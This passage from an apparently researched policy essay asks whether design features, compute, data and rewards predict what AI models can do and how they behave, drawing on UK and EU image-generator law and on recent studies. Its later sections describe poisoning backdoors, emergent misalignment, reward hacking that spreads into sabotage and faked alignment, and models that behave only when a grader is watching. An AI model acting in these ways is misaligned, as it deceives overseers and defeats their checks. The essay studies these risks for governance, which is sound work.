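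On this reading, a general image model built for illustration and advertising would probably fall outside the offence, even if a user could get it to produce an illegal image, because the developer would not have made it for that use. A user who did so would be breaking other laws. The word "facilitating" leaves some room for argument, and the courts have had little opportunity to settle it, since the official legislation website still listed this part of the Act as not yet in force in late August 2026.

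One proposed duty would have covered capabilities whether or not the developer intended them. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), a record of a March 2026 parliamentary debate, contains an amendment requiring providers of online services, including language models, to assess how likely people were to use the service to create abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom, the communications regulator, or to the National Crime Agency. Companies regulated by Ofcom would also have had to agree within 14 days on steps to reduce the risk. The enacted section on image generators does not include this duty.

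Criminal law also makes it harder to discover unintended capabilities. The most direct way to test whether a model can produce illegal images is to prompt it for one, but a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image. A document that the UK Parliament published with the Crime and Policing Bill explains that developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that their fixes work. The bill already allowed the government to authorise tests of image generators. A replacement clause, the "technology testing defence", widened this power so that regulations could give authorised people defences to the relevant offences. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to permit organisations to hold generators for testing.

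The exemption therefore depends on who is running the model and why. An authorised tester and an offender could type the same request into the same system and get the same image. A law that considers purpose can treat them differently, which a ban on a technical feature could not do without a similar exemption. However, independent researchers without authorisation can still be prosecuted, so fewer people can look for the problem.

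### The EU ban on nudification systems

The same British Act has a separate section on ["purported intimate image generators"], the nearest British parallel to the ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. That regulation added two items to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The EU ban goes further than either British offence in setting out what the maker of a general-purpose system must do.

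The first prohibition bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of "an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts", or of such a person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The second does the same for child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence. The first prohibition does not cover cartoons. It also does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture, such as changing the background, unless they expose more of the person or change the sexual activity shown.

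Whether a system is legal can depend on the consent of the people depicted, which an inspector cannot determine from the weights. Under the regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons for its articles, a system intended for intimate images should therefore come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

For providers, the ban applies in two situations. One is that producing the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose, as with a website that advertises itself as a way to undress people in photographs. The other covers systems that their makers intended for something else, and it has three elements:

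1. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
2. A user can get that output without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

All three have to hold. Applied to a few invented cases, the rule would work roughly as follows:

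| Case | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs without their consent | Yes, because of its purpose |
| A general image system can draw nude bodies but reliably refuses to depict real people without their consent | No |
| A general image system produces such pictures whenever a user rewords the request slightly, and its provider does nothing | Yes, because of its missing safeguards |
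| A designer uses that same unguarded system to draw furniture | Not to the designer, though it does to the provider |
| A user gets a prohibited image by accident | Not to the user |

A general image model that can produce such pictures but was not built to do so is therefore legal if the system around it has good enough safeguards. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images.

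Design features still matter, but in a different way than under a feature-based ban. An authority might cite many sexual images in the training data as evidence that the provider should have foreseen the result. The provider could keep those data and still comply by adding safeguards that work. Cleaning the training data is one of the measures the recitals suggest, alongside training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse.

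### How good do the safeguards have to be?

According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. To demonstrate this, someone has to run the system, try the requests a determined user would try, and count the failures, because a provider can't demonstrate it from the architecture or the training records. This second branch of the ban therefore depends on dynamic testing, even though its wording begins with a list of design features.

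For child sexual abuse material, such testing raises the same problem as in Britain. The recitals treat red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as legitimate where national law provides a defence. The most direct test may therefore be lawful for a provider in one country but not in another.

Because the ban applies to an AI system and not to a bare model, a filter counts towards the provider's compliance. In the philosophers' example of the packed glass, good packing would be enough to comply. This is sensible when a company runs the model on its own servers, where users cannot remove the filter, but less reassuring when the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run them without it. Under the recitals, providers should allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification", and what counts as a reasonable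 correction depends on how the provider released the system, including as open source. The article does not define a significant modification. Training a model further on thousands of new images would seem to qualify. Downloading a small add-on file that somebody else has already trained is a harder case, because it takes the user very little effort.

In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish commentary on the ban, Alexandersson (2026) notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not protect prohibited systems. A person who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for making the forbidden images may therefore be covered. Alexandersson finds it less clear whether the ban covers someone who only distributes the weights. If it doesn't, the developer of a general model could avoid responsibility by leaving others to build the system.

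The opposite worry is that the ban could hold developers responsible for whatever strangers do with their models. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published before the law passed, argued that providers should not be liable for misuse or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) if they take appropriate precautions and their systems do not explicitly facilitate such images. The final text largely follows this argument but also requires providers to respond when their precautions fail. A filter that was adequate at release may become inadequate once a way around it is widely known.

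The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. The European Commission's notice that day, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, lists maximum fines of €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, and published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Providers therefore have to comply before they have final guidance on what the Commission considers adequate.

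Software that clearly falls under a ban has also been a problem so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement, but these sites advertise what they do, so a better legal definition would not have made them easier to identify.

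### When nobody intended the capability

The three rules differ most in how they treat a general system that turns out to be able to do something harmful.

| Rule | What brings software under the rule | General system with an unintended harmful capability |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar control | A technical function, together with a design purpose | Probably outside, because nobody specially designed it for intrusion |
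| British image-generator offence | The use for which somebody made or adapted it | Probably outside |
| EU nudification ban | Its intended purpose, or a foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Inside, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate |

Lawmakers have moved away from defining dangerous software by its technical features, though three rules with different aims are weak evidence of a general trend. The Wassenaar members wanted to restrict exports, the British Parliament wanted to punish offenders, and the EU wanted to regulate products. The Wassenaar definition was also partly based on purpose from the start.

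Purpose is a better test than execution path because it distinguishes an attacker from a defender who uses the same technique. It works less well for models with many uses. GPT-4 wrote the harmful code for MalTerminal, but OpenAI had not specially designed GPT-4 to deliver intrusion software. A rule based on purpose could apply to MalTerminal's author but would not apply to GPT-4. That may be the right result for a model with millions of harmless users, but it gives the developer no legal reason to make the model refuse requests for harmful code.

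A duty to add safeguards provides that reason, and the EU could impose one because it had already decided which outputs to prevent. Apart from the question of consent, a tester can usually recognise a prohibited image on sight, and can look for such images by requesting them, as users do. Neither is true of a pricing program that has learned to punish price cuts, because no single price it charges is unlawful and the punishment appears only after a rival undercuts it.

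The EU's wording would also be difficult to extend to undiscovered dispositions. It requires providers to guard against outputs that are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that no tester has thought of, its misbehaviour is neither foreseeable nor reproducible, at least until someone comes across that situation. The provider of an online service could then add a safeguard within days, but a developer who had published the weights could not recall them.

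## Do size, compute and data predict what a model can do?

The EU's nudification ban makes the provider of a general-purpose system responsible only for reasonably foreseeable outputs. How much a developer can foresee depends on how closely a model's capabilities follow from choices made before training, such as parameter count, compute and data. Several laws use training compute to identify models that need attention, because a developer can estimate it before training the model.

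### Estimating training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and then about twice that work to calculate how each parameter should change. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. One with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 falls between the two. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) applies the rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10^25.

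Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that an NVIDIA A100, a processor used for AI training, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about a thousand A100s running at full speed for a year.

Size alone is a poor guide to compute, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would need about 2.9 × 10^24 operations for 15 trillion tokens, less than half as many as the 70-billion-parameter model above.

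Which training to count is also debatable. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. But they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the low end of that range, the 70-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with compute well above the EU threshold. Developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2024, so counting only pre-training would now leave out more computation.

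### What the thresholds trigger

No current law bans a model for exceeding a compute threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the provider takes on extra duties unless it successfully contests this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

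The proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to a ban. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, nobody could deploy a model above the threshold unless its developer took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and supplied whatever the department requested, including training data and weights. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day. In that summary, developers do not have to pass the test. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds that publishing a model's weights would count as deployment, and lists the bill as in committee since September 2025.

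| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
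| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | 10^26 | Take part in federal testing before deployment |

### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, but think it is the best first filter available. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. Compute is easy to calculate, and the company that supplies the computers can verify it without learning how the model works. Testing a model's capabilities is a better way to judge its risk, but nobody can do it before training. They would therefore use compute to decide which models to examine, and the results to decide which precautions to require.

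*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that these thresholds are popular mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute tracks risk well enough to set regulatory thresholds. As Osogami summarises her argument, a threshold has to change as data, training methods and architectures improve, and regulators should also test models for specific risks. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks how limited the thresholds' role is, since existing rules already use them mostly to trigger reporting and testing. This is a good defence of the duties the EU attaches to its threshold, but it wouldn't justify banning every model above it.

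Hooker is right that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. If the compute needed fell threefold in a year, a developer could match a model trained this year with 1.2 × 10^25 operations by using 4 × 10^24 next year, well under the EU threshold.

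Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a faster way to get below a threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its reasoning model R1, and the smaller models became far better at competition mathematics. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability, but their claim assumes a given architecture and training algorithm. Distillation can give a small model skills that were developed with someone else's compute. A regulator could count the larger model's compute as well, but might not know which model produced the data.

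Computation at run time causes a different problem, because a threshold for training compute doesn't count it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better when they can write more. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models also get extra training, so run-time computation doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the same weights can be more or less capable depending on how much computation a user gives them.

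Osogami explains why legislators can't simply add a second threshold for run-time computation. A system can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. Several users can also run copies of the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous solution.

These weaknesses matter less for a duty to test than for a ban, because testing a harmless model mostly just wastes effort. But neither kind of rule covers a dangerous model below the threshold.

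### Training loss is easier to predict than skills

The evidence linking compute to capability comes mostly from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens:

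loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The formula gives a loss of about 1.86 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.84 for the 100-billion-parameter one, which means that the typical probability each model assigns to the correct next token rises from 15.6% to 15.9%. These values are only illustrative, because both models are far larger than those used to fit the formula, which had at most about 16 billion parameters. But the formula contains no sudden change at 10^25 operations, and a loss of 1.84 does not indicate whether a model can write a working cyberattack.

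In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected skills, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small models lacked and larger ones had. They argued that nobody could have predicted these "emergent" abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a task has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden breakthrough on the whole task:

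| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Their explanation helps a forecaster who can measure the separate steps, but it is less reassuring for a regulator because many real harms are also all-or-nothing. For example, an attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a computer does not get in.

Later work suggests that better scoring does not make every skill predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend. Compute may therefore be a reasonable guide to a model's average performance across many tasks but a poor guide to the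 specific skill a legislator is worried about.

Chance also affects what a model can do. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained small language models of five sizes, using nine new seeds for each size. Most runs developed similarly, but there were a few outliers.

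*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences in particular skills. In tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data, some training runs learned a general method and others failed, though they differed only in the random seed. The chance of success changed gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump in performance.

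These were small models, and training a frontier model many times to measure how much its skills vary would be extremely expensive. If skills also vary between runs at that scale, two models with identical design features could differ in a dangerous skill.

### The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but decided not to release it to the public, largely because it was so good at attacking software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could repair their software before other developers' models caught up.

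Anthropic's announcement attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Claw Times quotes the company's security researchers as writing, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, repeats this account on Anthropic's authority.

The word "explicitly" leaves open how much the training contributed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the training data only in broad terms, as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A model trained on so much public material has almost certainly read a great deal about security flaws. Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, argues that targeted reinforcement learning, on tasks whose results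 a computer can check, is a more likely explanation for the model's abilities than general scaling. This is plausible because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked, but he inferred it from the model's performance.

Whatever the cause, skill at writing exploits grew much faster than skill at finding flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw before writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a far bigger difference on ExploitGym, which asks for working exploits of 898 known flaws. With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

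Outside evaluators also found an advance. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. The UK's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Forecasters could therefore have predicted that models would improve, but anyone who followed only the scores for reproducing flaws would have underestimated by how much.

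A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, is a better test of whether hacking skills can grow without special training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, says that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. The programmer Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it had intentionally avoided such training for both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The system card compares both with Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview:

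| Model | Programs in which it found an exploitable flaw or caused a memory crash | Average exploit milestones reached, out of 16 | Complete exploits in 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 5.56 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 10.14 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 10.80 | 132 |

The last two columns come from ExploitBench, a test that gives credit for each milestone on the way to a full exploit. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the average number of milestones less than doubled, while the number of complete exploits, which are what an attacker needs, rose from 2 to 99. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same pattern.

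If Anthropic's account is accurate, a ban on training models to hack would have allowed both Opus models, although one could almost never complete these exploits and the other often could. A wider ban on training models to write and understand code would probably have prevented the skill, but also removed one of the main reasons people use these models. Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5, especially on a test of attacking the Firefox browser, where it produced full exploits in 52% of attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Yet the two performed comparably on many general tests, so general ability probably doesn't fully explain the gap, and targeted training may still matter.

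Anthropic restricts how people use the skill instead. Separate classifiers monitor requests to Opus 5 and block those that look like attacks. Users may ask the model to search for flaws in source code, as programmers do to protect their own products, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to look. Verified security professionals can apply for exemptions. These controls work only while Anthropic runs the model itself.

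### Leaving hazardous facts out of the training data

A rule about training data is more likely to work when a capability depends on specific facts. A good programmer can often work out how to attack an unfamiliar program, but someone who has never read about a particular virus experiment can't easily deduce which mutations the researchers observed.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether leaving such facts out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning them. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold. The models had the same architecture and amount of training, but the researchers removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data.

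The filter worked in two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It approved any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the data.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strongest version skipped the second stage and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The two-stage version used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

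The researchers measured the effect with biology questions that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

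The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Circuit breaking alone | Filtered data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles | Protection quickly fails | Protection holds |
| Further training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text | Protection fails much sooner | Protection largely holds |
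| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Protection largely holds | Protection fails |
| Training on the biology text, then putting the answer in the prompt | Protection fails | Protection fails |

Combining the two techniques protected against more attacks than either did alone, but it too failed against the attack in the last row.

Filtering the training data is most useful for models with published weights, because it changes the model itself, whereas users can remove an output filter. A user can still add the filtered facts later, but has to find suitable text and pay for the training. That obstacle is modest so far, because the researchers' longest attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. A determined group could afford to train for much longer.

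The experiment also measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, which may require laboratory skills and long planning. And a much larger model might work out the missing facts from those that remain. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed like one trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Their largest model was still small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in frontier models.

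### Could a law require such filtering?

An inspector with access to the training data could check compliance without running the model, by applying an approved filter and seeing what it flags. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. At the same speed, a 15-trillion-token dataset would take about six weeks, which a large developer could easily manage. Making sure the developer has handed over all the data, including any it used for later fine-tuning, would be harder.

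The feature would be a poor way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. Most models learn from web text that contains some of these documents, so a ban would cover harmless and dangerous models at similar rates, and its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. But the ratio matters less here than it would for a ban that removes products from the market, because developers could comply by training on slightly different data. If the harm requires the facts left out, this change would also make the model safer.

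Filtering would mainly harm legitimate biology. When O'Brien and colleagues compared the two versions of the filter in the last part of training, the classifier approved nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged. A crude filter therefore deletes a lot of harmless science, and even a good one deletes dual-use knowledge that vaccine researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give trusted users access to a separate database of this knowledge, since the model can use facts that appear in its prompt.

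Anyone else who finds the right documents can do the same with published weights. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model probably adds little in that case, because a person who can find a document can also read it. That is reassuring when the answer is a single sentence in an abstract, as in their test, but less so when a capable model can combine hundreds of papers that the user would not understand.

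## Does training predict how a model will tend to behave?

A developer can keep a model from learning certain facts by leaving them out of the training data. Tendencies are harder to control this way, because a model can acquire one from data or rewards that seem unrelated to it. A rule about training can prevent a harmful tendency only if someone knows in advance which training choices produce it, and the evidence on whether people can predict this is mixed.

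### Same training, different tendencies

The early evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies had the same training data and differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

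A copy fails on these pairs if it treats a sentence as implying any other sentence made of the same words. This shortcut works on most ordinary questions, so the training data did little to rule it out, and which copies relied on it was a matter of chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) reports the same problem in several fields, including medical imaging. The imaging models did equally well on ordinary tests, but some did worse than others on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

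A recent experiment produced much larger differences. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times by reinforcement learning, with the same prompts in the same order each time. The model rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and used that rating as the reward. The 60 models all differed somewhat. The original model always identified itself correctly, while the trained ones gave identities ranging from Llama-3, a rival company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to be conscious or to have feelings, which the original always denied.

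Zhong calls this a toy project, and chance plays an unusually large role in it because a model that sets its own reward can reinforce whatever quirk appears first. With a fixed external reward, the runs might have turned out more alike, as most of the PolyPythias models did. But when chance determines the outcome, two models with identical design features can differ in their tendencies as well as their skills, and a ban on those features would apply to both or neither.

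### How insecure code led to hostile answers

Some training choices have large effects that hardly anyone expected. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

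One of the control experiments is evidence against banning insecure code from training data. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. According to the summary of the study in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the wider misbehaviour did not appear in this case, or when the code was secure. A filter that checked only the code would treat the two insecure datasets alike, although only one of them produced a hostile model. It would also remove material that is useful for teaching programmers to avoid such flaws.

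A likely explanation is that training changes a model's general character as well as its coding. Secretly giving a beginner dangerous code is malicious, and a model trained to do it may learn the malice along with the code. The same code is a helpful answer if a teacher has asked for the flaw.

Two groups turned this observation into a technique called inoculation prompting in 2025. The developer includes an instruction in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when people use the model. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the finished model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The model could already produce Spanish by following the instruction, so training did not have to make Spanish its default.

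The technique takes few resources and often works, but part of the tendency may remain. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that a model can still misbehave when it receives a prompt similar to the one used in training, which they call conditional misalignment. Because only a narrow range of prompts triggers this disposition, an inspector who never tries one will not detect it.

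Inoculation prompting means that training examples alone do not determine what a model learns. A law that banned examples of cheating, for instance, would also ban datasets in which one added sentence had made those examples much less harmful.

### Traits that leave no sign in the data

In these cases, an inspector who read the whole dataset, including the requests, would at least find something suspicious. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a trait can also pass through data in which a reader would find no sign of it.

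Researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed every answer that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. In another experiment, a hostile model passed on its hostility through number lists even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

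The transfer works mainly when the model that writes the data (the teacher) and the model that learns from them (the student) have the same starting weights. The instruction or training that gives the teacher its trait also slightly changes which numbers it tends to write. If the student started from the same weights, the weight adjustments that make it imitate those numbers also tend to reproduce the trait. A student with different starting weights needs different adjustments to imitate the same numbers, and these usually don't reproduce the trait.

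No rule about the content of training data could prevent a teacher model from passing a tendency to a student this way, because the words and numbers are harmless and the same lists would have little effect on another company's model. A rule about where the data come from would work better. A developer can record which model wrote each dataset, and an inspector can check whether that model and the student have a common ancestor. But related teachers and students are very common, since companies routinely use one version of a model to produce training data for the next. The inspector would also need a reason to suspect the teacher, and would have none if nobody had discovered its tendency.

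### When clean data makes bad data worse

A developer who finds suspicious examples might test them by training a small model on them alone. Clarke and colleagues found that this test can fail badly. They told Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. These "poisoned" examples contained no German words. The "clean" examples were lists the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them ordinary questions.

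| Training data | German answers when the user is Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 30,000 clean lists | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The last model still answered in English when given another name or no name. The name had become a trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long produced no German, so the extra training steps did not cause the effect.

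Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the student could associate German with either one. From these examples alone, training tends to associate it with the task, so the student doesn't speak German in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean examples include the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The student therefore learns to speak German in every conversation with Michael.

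The effect also appears in more worrying settings. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on how its work was scored, under an inoculation prompt that told it to care only about passing. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as an untrained model. When only a fifth of the data was cheating examples and the rest was ordinary answers, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but did not rise under a normal one.

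The models were small, and the effect needed a recognisable trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples. Unrelated training data, which real datasets contain in large amounts, weakened the effect but did not remove it. The finding is still a problem for any rule that approves datasets one at a time. Two suppliers could each sell a dataset that passes every test, including a trial run, and a developer who combined them would get a model with a backdoor. An inspector would have to examine the whole mixture, and the next company to buy either dataset would have a different mixture.

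### What a reward teaches

A rule could also target rewards, since the developer chooses them and can write them down. But a reward determines only which answers score well, not why a model gives them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Its training scores could not have revealed this, since running right and seeking the coin had always earned the same reward.

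The most familiar problem with rewards is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model might change a program so that it passes the tests without solving the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four training environments with different kinds of loopholes, and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

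Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Hubinger (2025), found that this habit can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to cooperate with people who had malicious aims, pretend to share its developers' goals, and attempt sabotage when working on the study's own code. Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

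Banning rewards with loopholes would be a sensible aim but a poor legal test, because developers usually don't discover a loophole until a model exploits it. The ban also wouldn't cover an experiment like Betley's, which involved no reward.

### Models that reason about the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly; it might leave a test program alone because it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its work) to notice any tampering. If it later concluded that nobody was checking, it would no longer have that reason to behave.

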